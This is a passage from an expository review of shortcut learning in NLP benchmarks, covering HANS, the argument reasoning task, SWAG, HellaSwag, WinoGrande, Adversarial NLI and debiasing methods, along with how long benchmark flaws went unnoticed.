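HANS is a challenge set, a set of test items built so that a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) designed it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test for three rules that a natural language inference model might learn, each a special case of the one before it.

| Rule | What it assumes a premise entails | Premise where it fails | Hypothesis |
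|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

A hypothesis-only baseline can't detect these rules, but they usually give the right label in MultiNLI. In its training data, McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the overlap rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation only in the premise, as when the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care". A model could handle those by learning a second shortcut about negation. The two narrower rules have even fewer exceptions. The subsequence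 rule has 1,274 pairs that support it and 72 that contradict it, and the constituent rule has 1,004 and 58.

To build HANS, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates for each rule, five where the rule gives the right answer and five where it doesn't. One template pairs the premise "The lawyer by the actor ran" with the hypothesis "The actor ran". A program filled each template 1,000 times, producing 30,000 items. The researchers chose nouns and verbs that could plausibly go together in any order, so a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it was absurd. They used only verbs that appear at least 50 times in the relevant constructions in MultiNLI's training data.

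"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including ESIM and BERT. All four were nearly perfect on the items where the rules work. Where the rules mislead, most scores were below 10%, although guessing would give 50%. BERT did best on sentences with "if" or "unless", getting about half right. It got none right when the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

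Scores this far below chance are informative, because a model that merely had difficulty with the sentences would have been right more often. People also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but their errors were different. Crowd workers averaged 76% and were about equally accurate on entailments (75%) and non-entailments (77%). These figures exclude more than half of the participants, who had failed simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%.

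HANS gives strong evidence that these models used a shortcut, but weak evidence that the shortcut inflated their MultiNLI scores. The overlap rule applies to only 0.6% of MultiNLI's training pairs. If the test set is similar, a model that solved all such pairs by this rule alone would gain less than one point. Looser versions of the rule, such as favouring entailment when most words match, could have a larger effect, but HANS does not measure that effect.

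### Training on the exceptions, and training again

McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new items from the HANS templates to the training data, an increase of about 8%. The retrained models did very well on HANS, except for one that had no access to word order. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI went from 84.1% to 84.4%, so it could reach about the same score without such a crude overlap rule. Two of the simpler models lost 3 and 6 points, which may mean that the rule, or something close to it, had helped them more.

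To check whether the retrained models had only learned the templates, the researchers held back six of the thirty templates at a time and tested on those. BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on one. It also correctly rejected "The senators ran" after "Unless the senators ran" every time, but it correctly accepted "The banker ran" after "Because the banker ran" only 3% of the time, down from 100% before the extra training. It seems to have gone from habitually accepting such clauses to habitually rejecting them. Jia and Liang's retrained reading model had likewise replaced one shortcut with another.

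The extra training also improved BERT's performance on an existing set of comparisons outside HANS, such as whether one animal is nastier than another. The improvement was large for short sentences and modest for long ones.

Retraining the same model on the same data can change the result. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the starting weights of its final classifier and the order of the examples. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on MultiNLI, but from 0% to 66% on the subject-object swaps in HANS. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a later finding that the runs that relied on word overlap ended up in a separate region of low loss from those that made more use of grammar.

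A single run is therefore weak evidence about BERT in general. Average scores on HANS can also mislead, because the shortcuts give the right answer on half of its items. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% overall, the same as one that guesses at random, so the items where the shortcuts fail should be scored separately.

### Reversing the claim of an argument

In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, a system receives a claim and a reason, and chooses which of two statements connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct connecting statement, called the warrant, is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

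BERT's best run scored 77% on the task, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found this suspicious because BERT had only 1,210 training examples and the task requires knowledge of the world. They had noticed something similar a year earlier, when an older model of theirs lost little accuracy when it ignored the claim (Niven and Kao, 2018, *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12*).

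They measured each cue word in two ways. Its coverage is the share of items in which it appears in only one of the two statements, and its productivity is how often that statement is the right one. If a system picks the statement with the cue word and guesses on all other items, then

accuracy = coverage × productivity + (1 − coverage)/2

Across the whole dataset, "not" appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of items (its coverage), and that statement was the correct one 61% of the time (its productivity). A rule that picks the statement with "not" and guesses on the remaining items scores about 57%. On the test items alone, the same rule scores only about 52%, so this word can't explain BERT's score by itself. But when Niven and Kao trained BERT on the two statements without the claim or reason, its best run reached 71%, so it must have combined many weaker cues.

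Niven and Kao could cancel these cues because the task's creators had written each wrong statement so that, together with the reason, it supported the opposite claim. For example, the wrong statement that every other search engine redirects to Google supports the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly. Niven and Kao added a second version of every item, with the claim negated and the other statement as the right answer. A system that uses only the two statements makes the same choice both times and is right exactly once, so it scores 50%. Adding the reason doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions.

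After training on the original items, BERT averaged 50% on this mirrored test, and its best run got 53%. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. It might still have learned some with better training data. This result is much stronger evidence of an inflated score than the HANS result, because the mirrored test covers the whole benchmark rather than a rare kind of sentence, and nearly all of BERT's advantage over guessing disappeared. Unfamiliar wording is unlikely to explain the drop, since most of the negated claims already existed elsewhere in the dataset.

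Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2017), who created the task, had come close to this discovery. In *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, they added mirrored items to the training data and found that their networks could then do no better than guess. They took this as a sign that words and phrases alone could not solve the task. The same result would also be expected if the networks had been relying on words and phrases until the mirroring made those cues useless.

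### Cues that need both sentences

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed how easily a baseline can miss a cue. They altered SNLI by adding one code word to each premise and another to each hypothesis. With letters standing for the code words, the pair determined the label as follows:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
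|---|---|---|---|
| A in the premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in the premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in the premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word occurs once with every label, so neither word alone gives any information about the label. A model given both words can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

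Real data doesn't contain planted code words, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a natural cue of this kind in the original SNLI. They gave a BERT classifier the hypothesis and only the last noun of the premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with the hypothesis alone to 74.6%, so adding one noun was enough to solve about 15% of the items the hypothesis-only version had missed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying, and the noun is "camera". The model correctly answered "contradiction", apparently because the children near cameras in its training captions were usually smiling.

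Feng and colleagues call this an artifact because the extra word looks useless to a person. That is debatable in the camera example, since someone who knew that people smile for photographs might make the same guess. Still, the result means that accuracy may be partly inflated even on the Hard part of SNLI, the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a hypothesis-only score is not an upper limit on what shortcuts can achieve.

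### Changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a high score from a partial-input baseline does not show that a model given the full input relies on cues. They compare the model to a person who learns a task from examples that allow cheating. The person has to cheat if half of each example is hidden, but may still learn to do the task properly when shown the whole example.

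To test this, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 91% with both sentences and 70% with only the hypothesis. They then took test items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had answered correctly, and rewrote the premise by hand so that the right label changed. One hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise, in which she walks the ox through a green field, contradicts it. In the new premise, the ox carries her across the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true.

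Such items resemble those in contrast sets, where people make small edits to test items, usually changing the right answer. The cues in the hypothesis stay the same, so a model that relied only on them would repeat its original answer and be wrong. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on 300 edited SNLI items, 50 for each change of label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
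|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | |

The average is 73%, compared with 16% for a word-based model. On another 300 items, from a related task about whether new information strengthens or weakens a hypothesis, RoBERTa got about 75%. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that the model had learned to use the premise despite the artifacts.

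The results support that conclusion, but "they don't" in the title is too strong. RoBERTa was right on only 42% of the items that changed from neutral to entailment, possibly because the purposes and extra details typical of neutral hypotheses still led it to predict the old label. Its average accuracy was also well below its usual 91%, though some of that drop may come from debatable labels. The two people who wrote and checked the items had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.78, which with three equally common labels means they agreed on about 85% of the items.

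RoBERTa solved most of these items even when the cues pointed to the wrong answer, so it could probably have solved many of the original items without the cues. A hypothesis-only score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that cues were responsible for 70 of the 91 points.

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, replaced the hand-written edits with an automatic test. In items that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, they swapped the premise for a random one from another item. The two sentences are then almost always unrelated, so the right answer is neutral. They defined attentiveness as the share of the model's answers that change after the swap.

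On MultiNLI, attentiveness varied from 47% to 82% across twelve trained models. It was at least 97% on RTE, a smaller inference dataset where hypothesis-only models did only slightly better than always choosing the most common label. Models trained on SQuAD 2.0, which includes unanswerable questions, also scored at least 97%, although Elazar and colleagues' question-only baseline reached 98.5%. The contrast between that baseline and the attentiveness scores needs some caution, because 98.5% is surprisingly high given how badly Kaushik and Lipton's question-only model did on the original SQuAD. High attentiveness also doesn't rule out all shortcuts. A model that judges by word overlap would score high, because two random sentences share few words.

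These two studies often differ more in how they describe their results than in the results themselves. The base version of RoBERTa changed its answer 73% of the time in Elazar and colleagues' test on MultiNLI, and was right on 73% of Srikanth and Rudinger's edited SNLI items. The datasets and edits differ, so the exact match is a coincidence, but in both studies the model usually responded to the premise and sometimes ignored it.

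Elazar and colleagues also added pairs with swapped premises to the training data for T5, another language model. Attentiveness on MultiNLI rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 89.3%. The earlier accuracy may still have depended on ignoring the premise, because T5 may only have learned to answer "neutral" when the two sentences are about different things, while still using the old cues on ordinary pairs.

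### Scores in 2025 and 2026

More recent language models do better on HANS. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025), GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MultiNLI without any examples or further training. A BERT model trained on MultiNLI scored 52% on HANS in the same study and answered "entailment" on almost 95% of the items. GPT-4o's score is above the crowd workers' 76% but well below the linguists' 97%.

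When the experimenters also gave GPT-4o a diagram of each sentence's meaning, its HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. They attribute both changes to the diagrams, which exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model more likely to reject an entailment. A higher score on a challenge set can come from a new bias that offsets the old one.

Models trained on the older data still do badly on the misleading items. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that LLaMA and Qwen models trained on a small part of MultiNLI scored 39% and 45% on the HANS items where the answer is not entailment. A new training method raised these scores to 47.5% and 50%, which is still no better than chance.

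In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) looked for shortcuts in eight language models, including Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. They took premises from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so that no model could have trained on the items. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, following either MultiNLI's instructions or instructions that ruled out its best-known cues. Volunteers then checked the labels, leaving 168 items in the MultiNLI style and 148 without those cues.

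The researchers removed words from the sentences and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained. Removing nouns takes away much of the meaning but leaves cue words such as "not" and "never", whereas keeping only nouns and verbs removes those cue words.

| | MultiNLI style | Without the usual cues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on intact items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| Advantage kept without nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
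| Advantage kept with only nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

When the cue words remained, every model kept more of its advantage on the MultiNLI-style items than on the items without the usual cues. The order reversed for all seven models that were tested with the cue words missing. The models can therefore still use these cues, but they hardly needed them on intact sentences. Each model's accuracy was only 1 to 5 points lower on the items without the usual cues, so if the cues inflated scores on the MultiNLI-style items, the effect was small. The comparison is not exact, because most items had only one human checker and the hypotheses without cues were longer. A model may also treat a whole sentence differently from one with words removed, a limitation shared by tests that remove shape or texture from photographs.

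Current models still make mistakes on some public tests of inference. The eight models averaged between 51% and 78% on ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool earlier models. Guessing would score about 33%. Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, scored highest, though on a smaller sample.

Public test sets may also have leaked into the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an open collection similar to the one used to train two of their models, and found 21% of MultiNLI's premises and over 70% of the premises in the first two parts of ANLI, but only 1% to 4% of the longer hypotheses. Models did not handle missing words better on the items whose premises they had probably seen. The search could find only exact copies and did not cover HANS. For most of the models, nobody outside the companies can search the training data.

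HANS is especially easy to train for, as the retrained models showed. Its templates have been public since 2019, and a program can generate unlimited examples from them. A low score on HANS is still good evidence of a shortcut, because leaked items would tend to raise the score. But when a model's training data is unknown, a high score is much weaker evidence that it has no such shortcut. New templates with different sentence structures would be a better test and would take little effort to write.

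## Repairing benchmarks by balancing, filtering and adversarial writing

Deleting the items that contain a cue can create another cue, as Gururangan and colleagues explain. If SNLI lost every contradiction containing "no", the remaining examples with that word would all be entailments or neutral, and a model could learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented dataset, that "not" appears in 480 contradictions, 60 entailments and 60 neutral hypotheses. Deleting all 480 contradictions would leave only two possible labels for hypotheses containing "not", so a model could guess correctly half the time instead of a third. Keeping 60 of the contradictions would balance the word across the labels, but it would still remove 420 items and could upset the balance of other words that appear in them.

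Deletion also removes items that require real inferences, such as inferring "animal" from "dog". Gururangan and colleagues therefore prefer to balance cues across labels, as the paired photographs in visual question answering do. For new datasets, they suggest trying different instructions or using a program that flags overused writing strategies.

### SWAG and the endings that BERT recognised

In *SWAG*, Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) tried to avoid the habits of human writers by having a language model write the wrong answers. Each question gives a video caption and the beginning of the next one, such as "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and a system chooses among four endings. The right ending comes from the real next caption, in which she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

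The researchers selected the wrong endings by adversarial filtering, which means removing or replacing items that a chosen model finds easy:

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each question, and the program starts with a few of them.
2. The program splits the questions at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
3. In the other 20%, it finds wrong endings that the classifier scores below the real one. It replaces two of these per question with endings that the classifier finds more convincing.
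4. It repeats this with new splits until the classifier stops getting worse, leaving nine wrong endings per question.
5. Crowd workers compare the real ending with five of the wrong ones and mark any that are gibberish.

The classifier combined four simple models that used stylistic features such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly chance. People scored 88% on the finished questions, and the best model scored below 60%.

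BERT appeared two months later and scored over 86%. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) investigated how it did so. BERT scored 86.7% with the whole question and 74.8% when they trained and tested it on the endings alone. Shuffling the words within each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With no context and shuffled endings, it scored 60.4%, more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

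The main weakness was the small language model that had written the endings. When the researchers repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier, BERT's accuracy on the small model's endings never fell below about 75%, because too few of them could pass as human. When GPT, a stronger language model, wrote the endings, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%.

### HellaSwag, from 47% to 92%

For HellaSwag, Zellers and colleagues used GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. They added WikiHow how-to articles to the video captions and made the articles' endings two sentences long. Longer endings gave GPT more chances to write something people would recognize as absurd, but at three sentences BERT also got better at spotting the wrong ones. People at first chose the right ending for the video captions only 60% of the time, so, over several rounds, workers replaced wrong endings that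 seemed realistic.

People scored 95.6% on the finished test and BERT scored 47.3%. From the results of existing models, the researchers estimated that reaching human accuracy would take over 100,000 years of computing on one graphics processor, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Both improved, and *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 92% for Qwen 2.5, a language model with 32 billion parameters.

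Chizhov and colleagues doubt that such scores measure common sense. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check all 10,042 questions in the public validation set, and compared a sample of its judgments with human judgments. The model flagged utterly implausible wording in the wrong endings of 85.1% of the questions. For example, one ending recommends improving a car seat's colour with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl" seats.

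It also found grammatical errors or typos in 24.1% of the right endings and in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because each question has three wrong endings. If each wrong ending had a 24.1% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, about 56% of the sets would contain at least one error.

Removing the context gives stronger evidence. About 68% of the models' answers stayed the same, and Qwen 2.5 still scored about 70%. That is 45 points above the 25% expected from guessing, or two thirds of its 67-point margin with the context. OLMo 2, a model of the same size, fell further, from 86% to 50%.

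Chizhov and colleagues attribute this to flaws in the benchmark and not merely to contamination. When models had to choose a numbered answer, the researchers shuffled the options. This prevents a model from using a memorised option number, but it could still use a memorised sentence. The WikiHow endings come from public web pages, so some models may have recognised the real text.

The flaws also follow from HellaSwag's design. Its wrong endings were meant to be ridiculous to people but hard for BERT to tell from real ones, so a model that is better than BERT at processing language can often reject them for the same reason people do. Rejecting a nonsensical ending takes some skill with language, but it doesn't require working out what happens next.

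### AFLite and WinoGrande

The Winograd Schema Challenge uses pairs of nearly identical sentences, called twins. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", "it" means the trophy, but if "large" is changed to "small", "it" means the suitcase. By 2019, language models were scoring around 90% on versions of the test. For *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers write a much larger set and filtered it with an algorithm called AFLite.

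Unlike SWAG's method, AFLite removes whole questions and doesn't generate new answers. After other workers had checked the questions, about 53,000 remained. The filtering then had six steps:

1. Train RoBERTa on 6,000 of the questions, then discard those questions.
2. Use this model to convert each of the other 47,000 into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
3. Train a simple linear classifier on the embeddings of 10,000 random questions and have it answer the rest. Do this 64 times with different random selections.
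4. Score each question by the share of these answers that were right.
5. Remove up to 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
6. Repeat from step 3 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

For example, if 50 of the classifiers answer a question and 45 are right, the question scores 0.9 and is a candidate for removal. Retraining the classifiers after each removal helps with the problem that Gururangan and colleagues described. If removing some questions reverses a cue, the next classifiers can learn the reversed cue, and the algorithm can then remove the questions whose answers that cue reveals.

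Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, explain what the algorithm approximates. If *s*(*i*) is the score of question *i*, the expected accuracy of the classifiers on a set *S* is

R(*S*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ *s*(*i*)

The ideal filter would find the subset of a given size with the lowest R. There are far too many subsets to check, so AFLite removes the most predictable questions a few at a time.

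The filter left 12,282 questions. It flagged a pair of sentences in which a monkey loved the balls but ignored the blocks because he found them "exciting" in one version and "dull" in the other. A model can work out what "them" refers to by matching "exciting" with the balls, which the monkey loved. Counting words would not reveal this cue, since it depends on two parts of the sentence having the same tone. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the filtered test, and people scored 94.0%.

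*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that a system called UNICORN had reached 91.2% by 2021, but argues that this score reflects little progress in common-sense reasoning. Some later general-purpose models scored lower. *WinoWhat* (2025) lists 87.5% for GPT-4, which was given a few examples, and 83.7% for Gemma 2 27B.

Filtering with AFLite also weakened the safeguard of writing questions in twins, because it often removed just one of the two. As with the paired photographs, a model that uses only what the twins share can't get both right. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimate that about a third of the remaining questions have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half.

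RoBERTa's 79.1% also came from training on the unfiltered questions. When Sakaguchi and colleagues trained it on the 9,248 filtered training questions, it did no better than chance. The amount of data can't explain this, because RoBERTa reached 74.7% with 10,234 unfiltered questions. The removed questions may have taught RoBERTa something useful about the task, or the test may still contain cues that a linear classifier can't find.

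Le Bras and colleagues then applied AFLite to SNLI, cutting its training pairs from 550,000 to 182,000. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% on the original data to 62% on the filtered version. They also tested whether training on the filtered pairs made RoBERTa rely less on shortcuts, using the HANS items where word-matching rules give the wrong answer.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
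|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 pairs | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 pairs | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

This is good evidence that filtering can improve training data, although two of the scores remain below 50%. The benefit was less general than the HANS scores alone would suggest. On seven other groups of test items, training on the filtered data instead of all of SNLI changed accuracy by less than three points, and accuracy fell in three of those groups.

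### People writing against a model

In Adversarial NLI (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2020), people took over the search for difficult items. Workers wrote hypotheses much as they had for MultiNLI, but the researchers encouraged them to find ones that a trained model would get wrong. The data were collected in three rounds, and the table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round after different training. The first row comes from *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020), and the others from Le Bras and colleagues.

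| Training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 MultiNLI pairs | 33.4% | 27.0% | 28.7% |
| SNLI, then that round's training data | 58.5% | 48.3% | 50.1% |
| Filtered SNLI, then that round's training data | 65.1% | 49.1% | 52.8% |

The model in the first row scored 83.9% on MultiNLI but did worse than guessing in the second and third rounds. This makes sense if the writers had found sentences that mislead similarly trained models. The low scores therefore partly reflect how the writers chose the items, not only how difficult inference is.

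This repair has lasted longer than SWAG or WinoGrande, since none of the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in 2026 averaged above 78%. But a model can get an item wrong because the item requires a difficult inference, is oddly worded or has a debatable label. The low scores alone don't show which reason is most common.

Vania and colleagues found that hypothesis-only models did no better than guessing on any of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. This is only weak evidence that the dataset's hypotheses are free of cues to the label, because they had trained the models on small samples of other datasets. A better check would be to train a model on Adversarial NLI's own hypotheses.

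### The objection to choosing items by a model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that filtering against one model ties the test to that model's weaknesses. Suppose a task involves ten equally common kinds of inference and the filtering model handles seven of them well. The filtered test will consist mostly of the other three. A new model could lack one of the seven abilities and still score higher. MMMU-Pro and B-Clean also depend on the choice of models, because they remove questions that certain models answer without the image.

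When Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to ImageNet, for example, the butterfly pictures it kept were more varied than those it removed, and included a cocoon. The researchers regard this variety as a sign of a more accurate benchmark. Rare cases belong in a test of object recognition, but a test made up mainly of them would poorly measure how well a model recognises ordinary butterflies.

Zellers and colleagues' HellaSwag results partly answer the objection that filtering against one model makes a test hard only for that model. They filtered against BERT, but the test was also hard for every other model they tried, at least among models of that time. The best model on SWAG before BERT fell from 59% on that test to 33.3% on HellaSwag, and BERT still had the highest score.

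Their results with different filters further support the objection. On WikiHow questions that people had not yet checked, BERT-Large scored about 41% when it had been the filter and 63% when a smaller version of BERT had been. A somewhat stronger model could thus regain much of the lost accuracy without any change in the task.

Zellers and colleagues also argue that benchmarks should change as models improve. When models solve HellaSwag, researchers should build a new version, using the best available models to write and filter the wrong answers. They should call the task solved only when this process no longer produces questions that models fail. Sakaguchi and colleagues likewise call for datasets that evolve with the models.

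Updating a test against each new model would keep it difficult, but wouldn't resolve the concern about coverage, because each version would concentrate on the latest model's mistakes. Scores on different versions also wouldn't be comparable. Reporting results on an unfiltered sample as well would show whether models had lost abilities that the filtered test no longer measures.

### Replacing the writers

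Vania and colleagues tested whether they could avoid the cues by not asking workers to write hypotheses. One program paired similar sentences from news articles or Wikipedia. Another took matching sentences from Wikipedia in different languages and translated the non-English one into English. Workers only labelled the pairs, so the same money bought about twice as many pairs as it did when workers wrote the hypotheses.

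This weakened the links between single words and labels but strengthened the link between word overlap and labels. In the training data from news articles, the two sentences in a pair shared on average 47% of their distinct words for entailments and 22% for contradictions. For pairs written in the usual way, the figures were 24% and 18%. The workers also agreed less often about the labels of the automatic pairs.

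RoBERTa got its highest average across nine tests, 56.6%, after training on written pairs from news. Training on automatic pairs gave averages of 48.7% to 53.8%. The average favours written data, since people had written the hypotheses in six of the nine tests. On the three tests made of automatic pairs, models trained on automatic pairs usually did better. But as extra training for five other language tasks, the automatic pairs lowered RoBERTa's average by 3.7 to 5.3 points, while the written pairs changed it by half a point or less.

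Vania and colleagues conclude that ordinary writing remains the best available method. They cite Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), who kept human writing but tried four changes to the procedure and found that none improved the data. Both groups mainly judged the data by how well it trained models, but a method that produces worse training data could still produce a better test.

### Balancing the training instead of the test

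Researchers can also leave the data alone and change how much each item influences training. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, first had BERT estimate the probability P(*y* | *h*) of each item's label *y* from its hypothesis *h* alone. They then gave the item a weight of

*w* = 1 / [(1 − ε) P(*y* | *h*) + ε]

The small number ε prevents very large weights when the probability is close to zero. With ε = 0, each contradiction containing "not" in the invented dataset has a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25, and each of the other items with "not" has a weight of 10. The 480 contradictions, 60 entailments and 60 neutral items then have a total weight of 600 for each label, so the weights balance "not" across the three labels without deleting any items.

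Zhang and colleagues trained DIIN, a model that reads both the premise and the hypothesis, on SNLI with different weights on the training examples. They also tested it on two of the judged datasets, SICK and JOCI. The last row gives the AUC of a hypothesis-only model trained with the same weights and tested on SNLI.

| | Ordinary training | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, all | 87.0% | 83.6% | 78.9% |
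| SNLI, Easy | 93.5% | 87.3% | 80.7% |
| SNLI, Hard | 73.8% | 76.0% | 75.4% |
| SICK | 52.1% | 53.5% | 52.7% |
| JOCI | 45.6% | 47.8% | 46.2% |
| Hypothesis-only AUC | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Stronger balancing brought the hypothesis-only model close to chance. DIIN lost 8 points on SNLI, mostly on the Easy items, where the cues had helped it. It gained only one or two points on the Hard items and the other datasets. The gain on JOCI was larger after training on MultiNLI, whose cues are misleading on JOCI. With ε = 0.02, JOCI accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.6%.

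Product-of-experts training, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer used for this purpose in 2019, combines two models. Researchers first train a model on the hypothesis alone and fix its weights. They then train the main model, which sees the premise *p* and the hypothesis *h*, on the normalised product of the two predictions:

P(*y* | *p*, *h*) ∝ P_main(*y* | *p*, *h*) × P_cue(*y* | *h*)

After training, researchers use the main model alone. Suppose the cue model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 whenever it sees "not", and the main model starts with equal probabilities for all three labels. Multiplying the two models' probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 then also gives contradiction 0.8. With the usual loss, each of the 480 contradictions containing "not" pushes the main model towards "contradiction" with a strength of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2, and each of the other 120 items containing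 the word pushes it away with a strength of 0.8. Both totals are 96, so they cancel, and linking "not" to contradiction would not reduce the main model's training loss.

*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) reports that a small model scored 89.10% on SNLI with product-of-experts training and 89.30% with ordinary training. The method therefore lowered accuracy by 0.20 points, although a later passage in the paper describes this as the loss from removing it. The model agreed with a hypothesis-only model on 45.00% of its answers, down from 49.85% with ordinary training. The new rate is close to the 45.80% expected of a perfect model, which would agree with the hypothesis-only model only when that model was correct, and the paper's table gives its accuracy as 45.80%.

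However, Mathew's formula is not a product of two predictions. It multiplies each item's loss by a weight proportional to

1 / (*c*^λ + ε)

where *c* is the hypothesis-only model's highest probability for any label, and λ is 1.5. In the invented dataset, *c* is 0.8 for every item containing "not", including the exceptions, so they all get the same weight. The word would still indicate contradiction 80% of the time. This method reduces the influence of items with strong cues but doesn't balance the cues.

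The paper is also weak evidence because its abstract gives the hypothesis-only accuracy as 57.7%, not 45.80%, and its comparison of different values of λ is a simulation. In any case, changing the training would not change SNLI's test items, so other models could still score well on them by using the cues.

### How long the repaired tests stayed difficult

High scores on a repaired test don't prove that models have found a new shortcut, since a model with the intended ability would also score high. How soon models reach high scores also depends on when better models appear. SWAG, for example, came out just before BERT.

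| Repair | Cue removed or weakened | New or remaining problem | Time until high scores returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting items with a cue word | The word's link to one label | The word rules that label out, and real inferences disappear | No repaired test to score |
| SWAG | Differences in style that simple classifiers could detect | BERT could still recognise the generated endings | About two months (86%) |
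| HellaSwag | Differences that BERT could detect | Later models can reject many wrong endings as nonsense | Six years at most (about 92%) |
| WinoGrande | Patterns that a linear classifier could find | Many questions lost their twins | About two years (91%) |
| Adversarial NLI | Cues that misled the model the writers faced | The items depend on that model's mistakes | Not in the 2026 test (51–78%) |
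| Automatic pairing | Writers' word habits | Stronger overlap cue and less agreement on labels | No later scores to compare |
| Weighting and product-of-experts training | The influence of a known cue on training | The test still contains the cue | Does not apply, as the test is unchanged |

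## How long the gap between benchmark and ability went unnoticed

Shortcuts are harder to notice in a new benchmark than in a repaired one, because the high scores they produce look like progress. Researchers who repair a benchmark already suspect a shortcut, so they watch for scores that climb back too quickly. The discovery lag is the time from a benchmark's release to the first published demonstration that a shortcut solves much of it.

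No published study appears to have systematically measured how long these gaps went unnoticed, so the figures below are an original count. The closest work addresses related questions. Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, write that annotation artifacts and other faults can easily go undiscovered long after a dataset's release, but they don't estimate how long. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, survey 373 studies and cite an analysis that found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Saturation means that the leading models' scores are too close to tell the models apart, which can happen with or without a shortcut.

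### Nine benchmarks and one measuring instrument

The table dates each paper by its first public version, often a preprint. A demonstration is an experiment on the benchmark itself whose authors point out that a system can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A public sign is an earlier result or remark that suggested this without establishing it. A change of practice is a repaired, replacement or additional test that other researchers could adopt. Unpublished work does not count, which makes a large difference for SNLI.

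| Benchmark | Release | First public sign | First demonstration | Lag | First change of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
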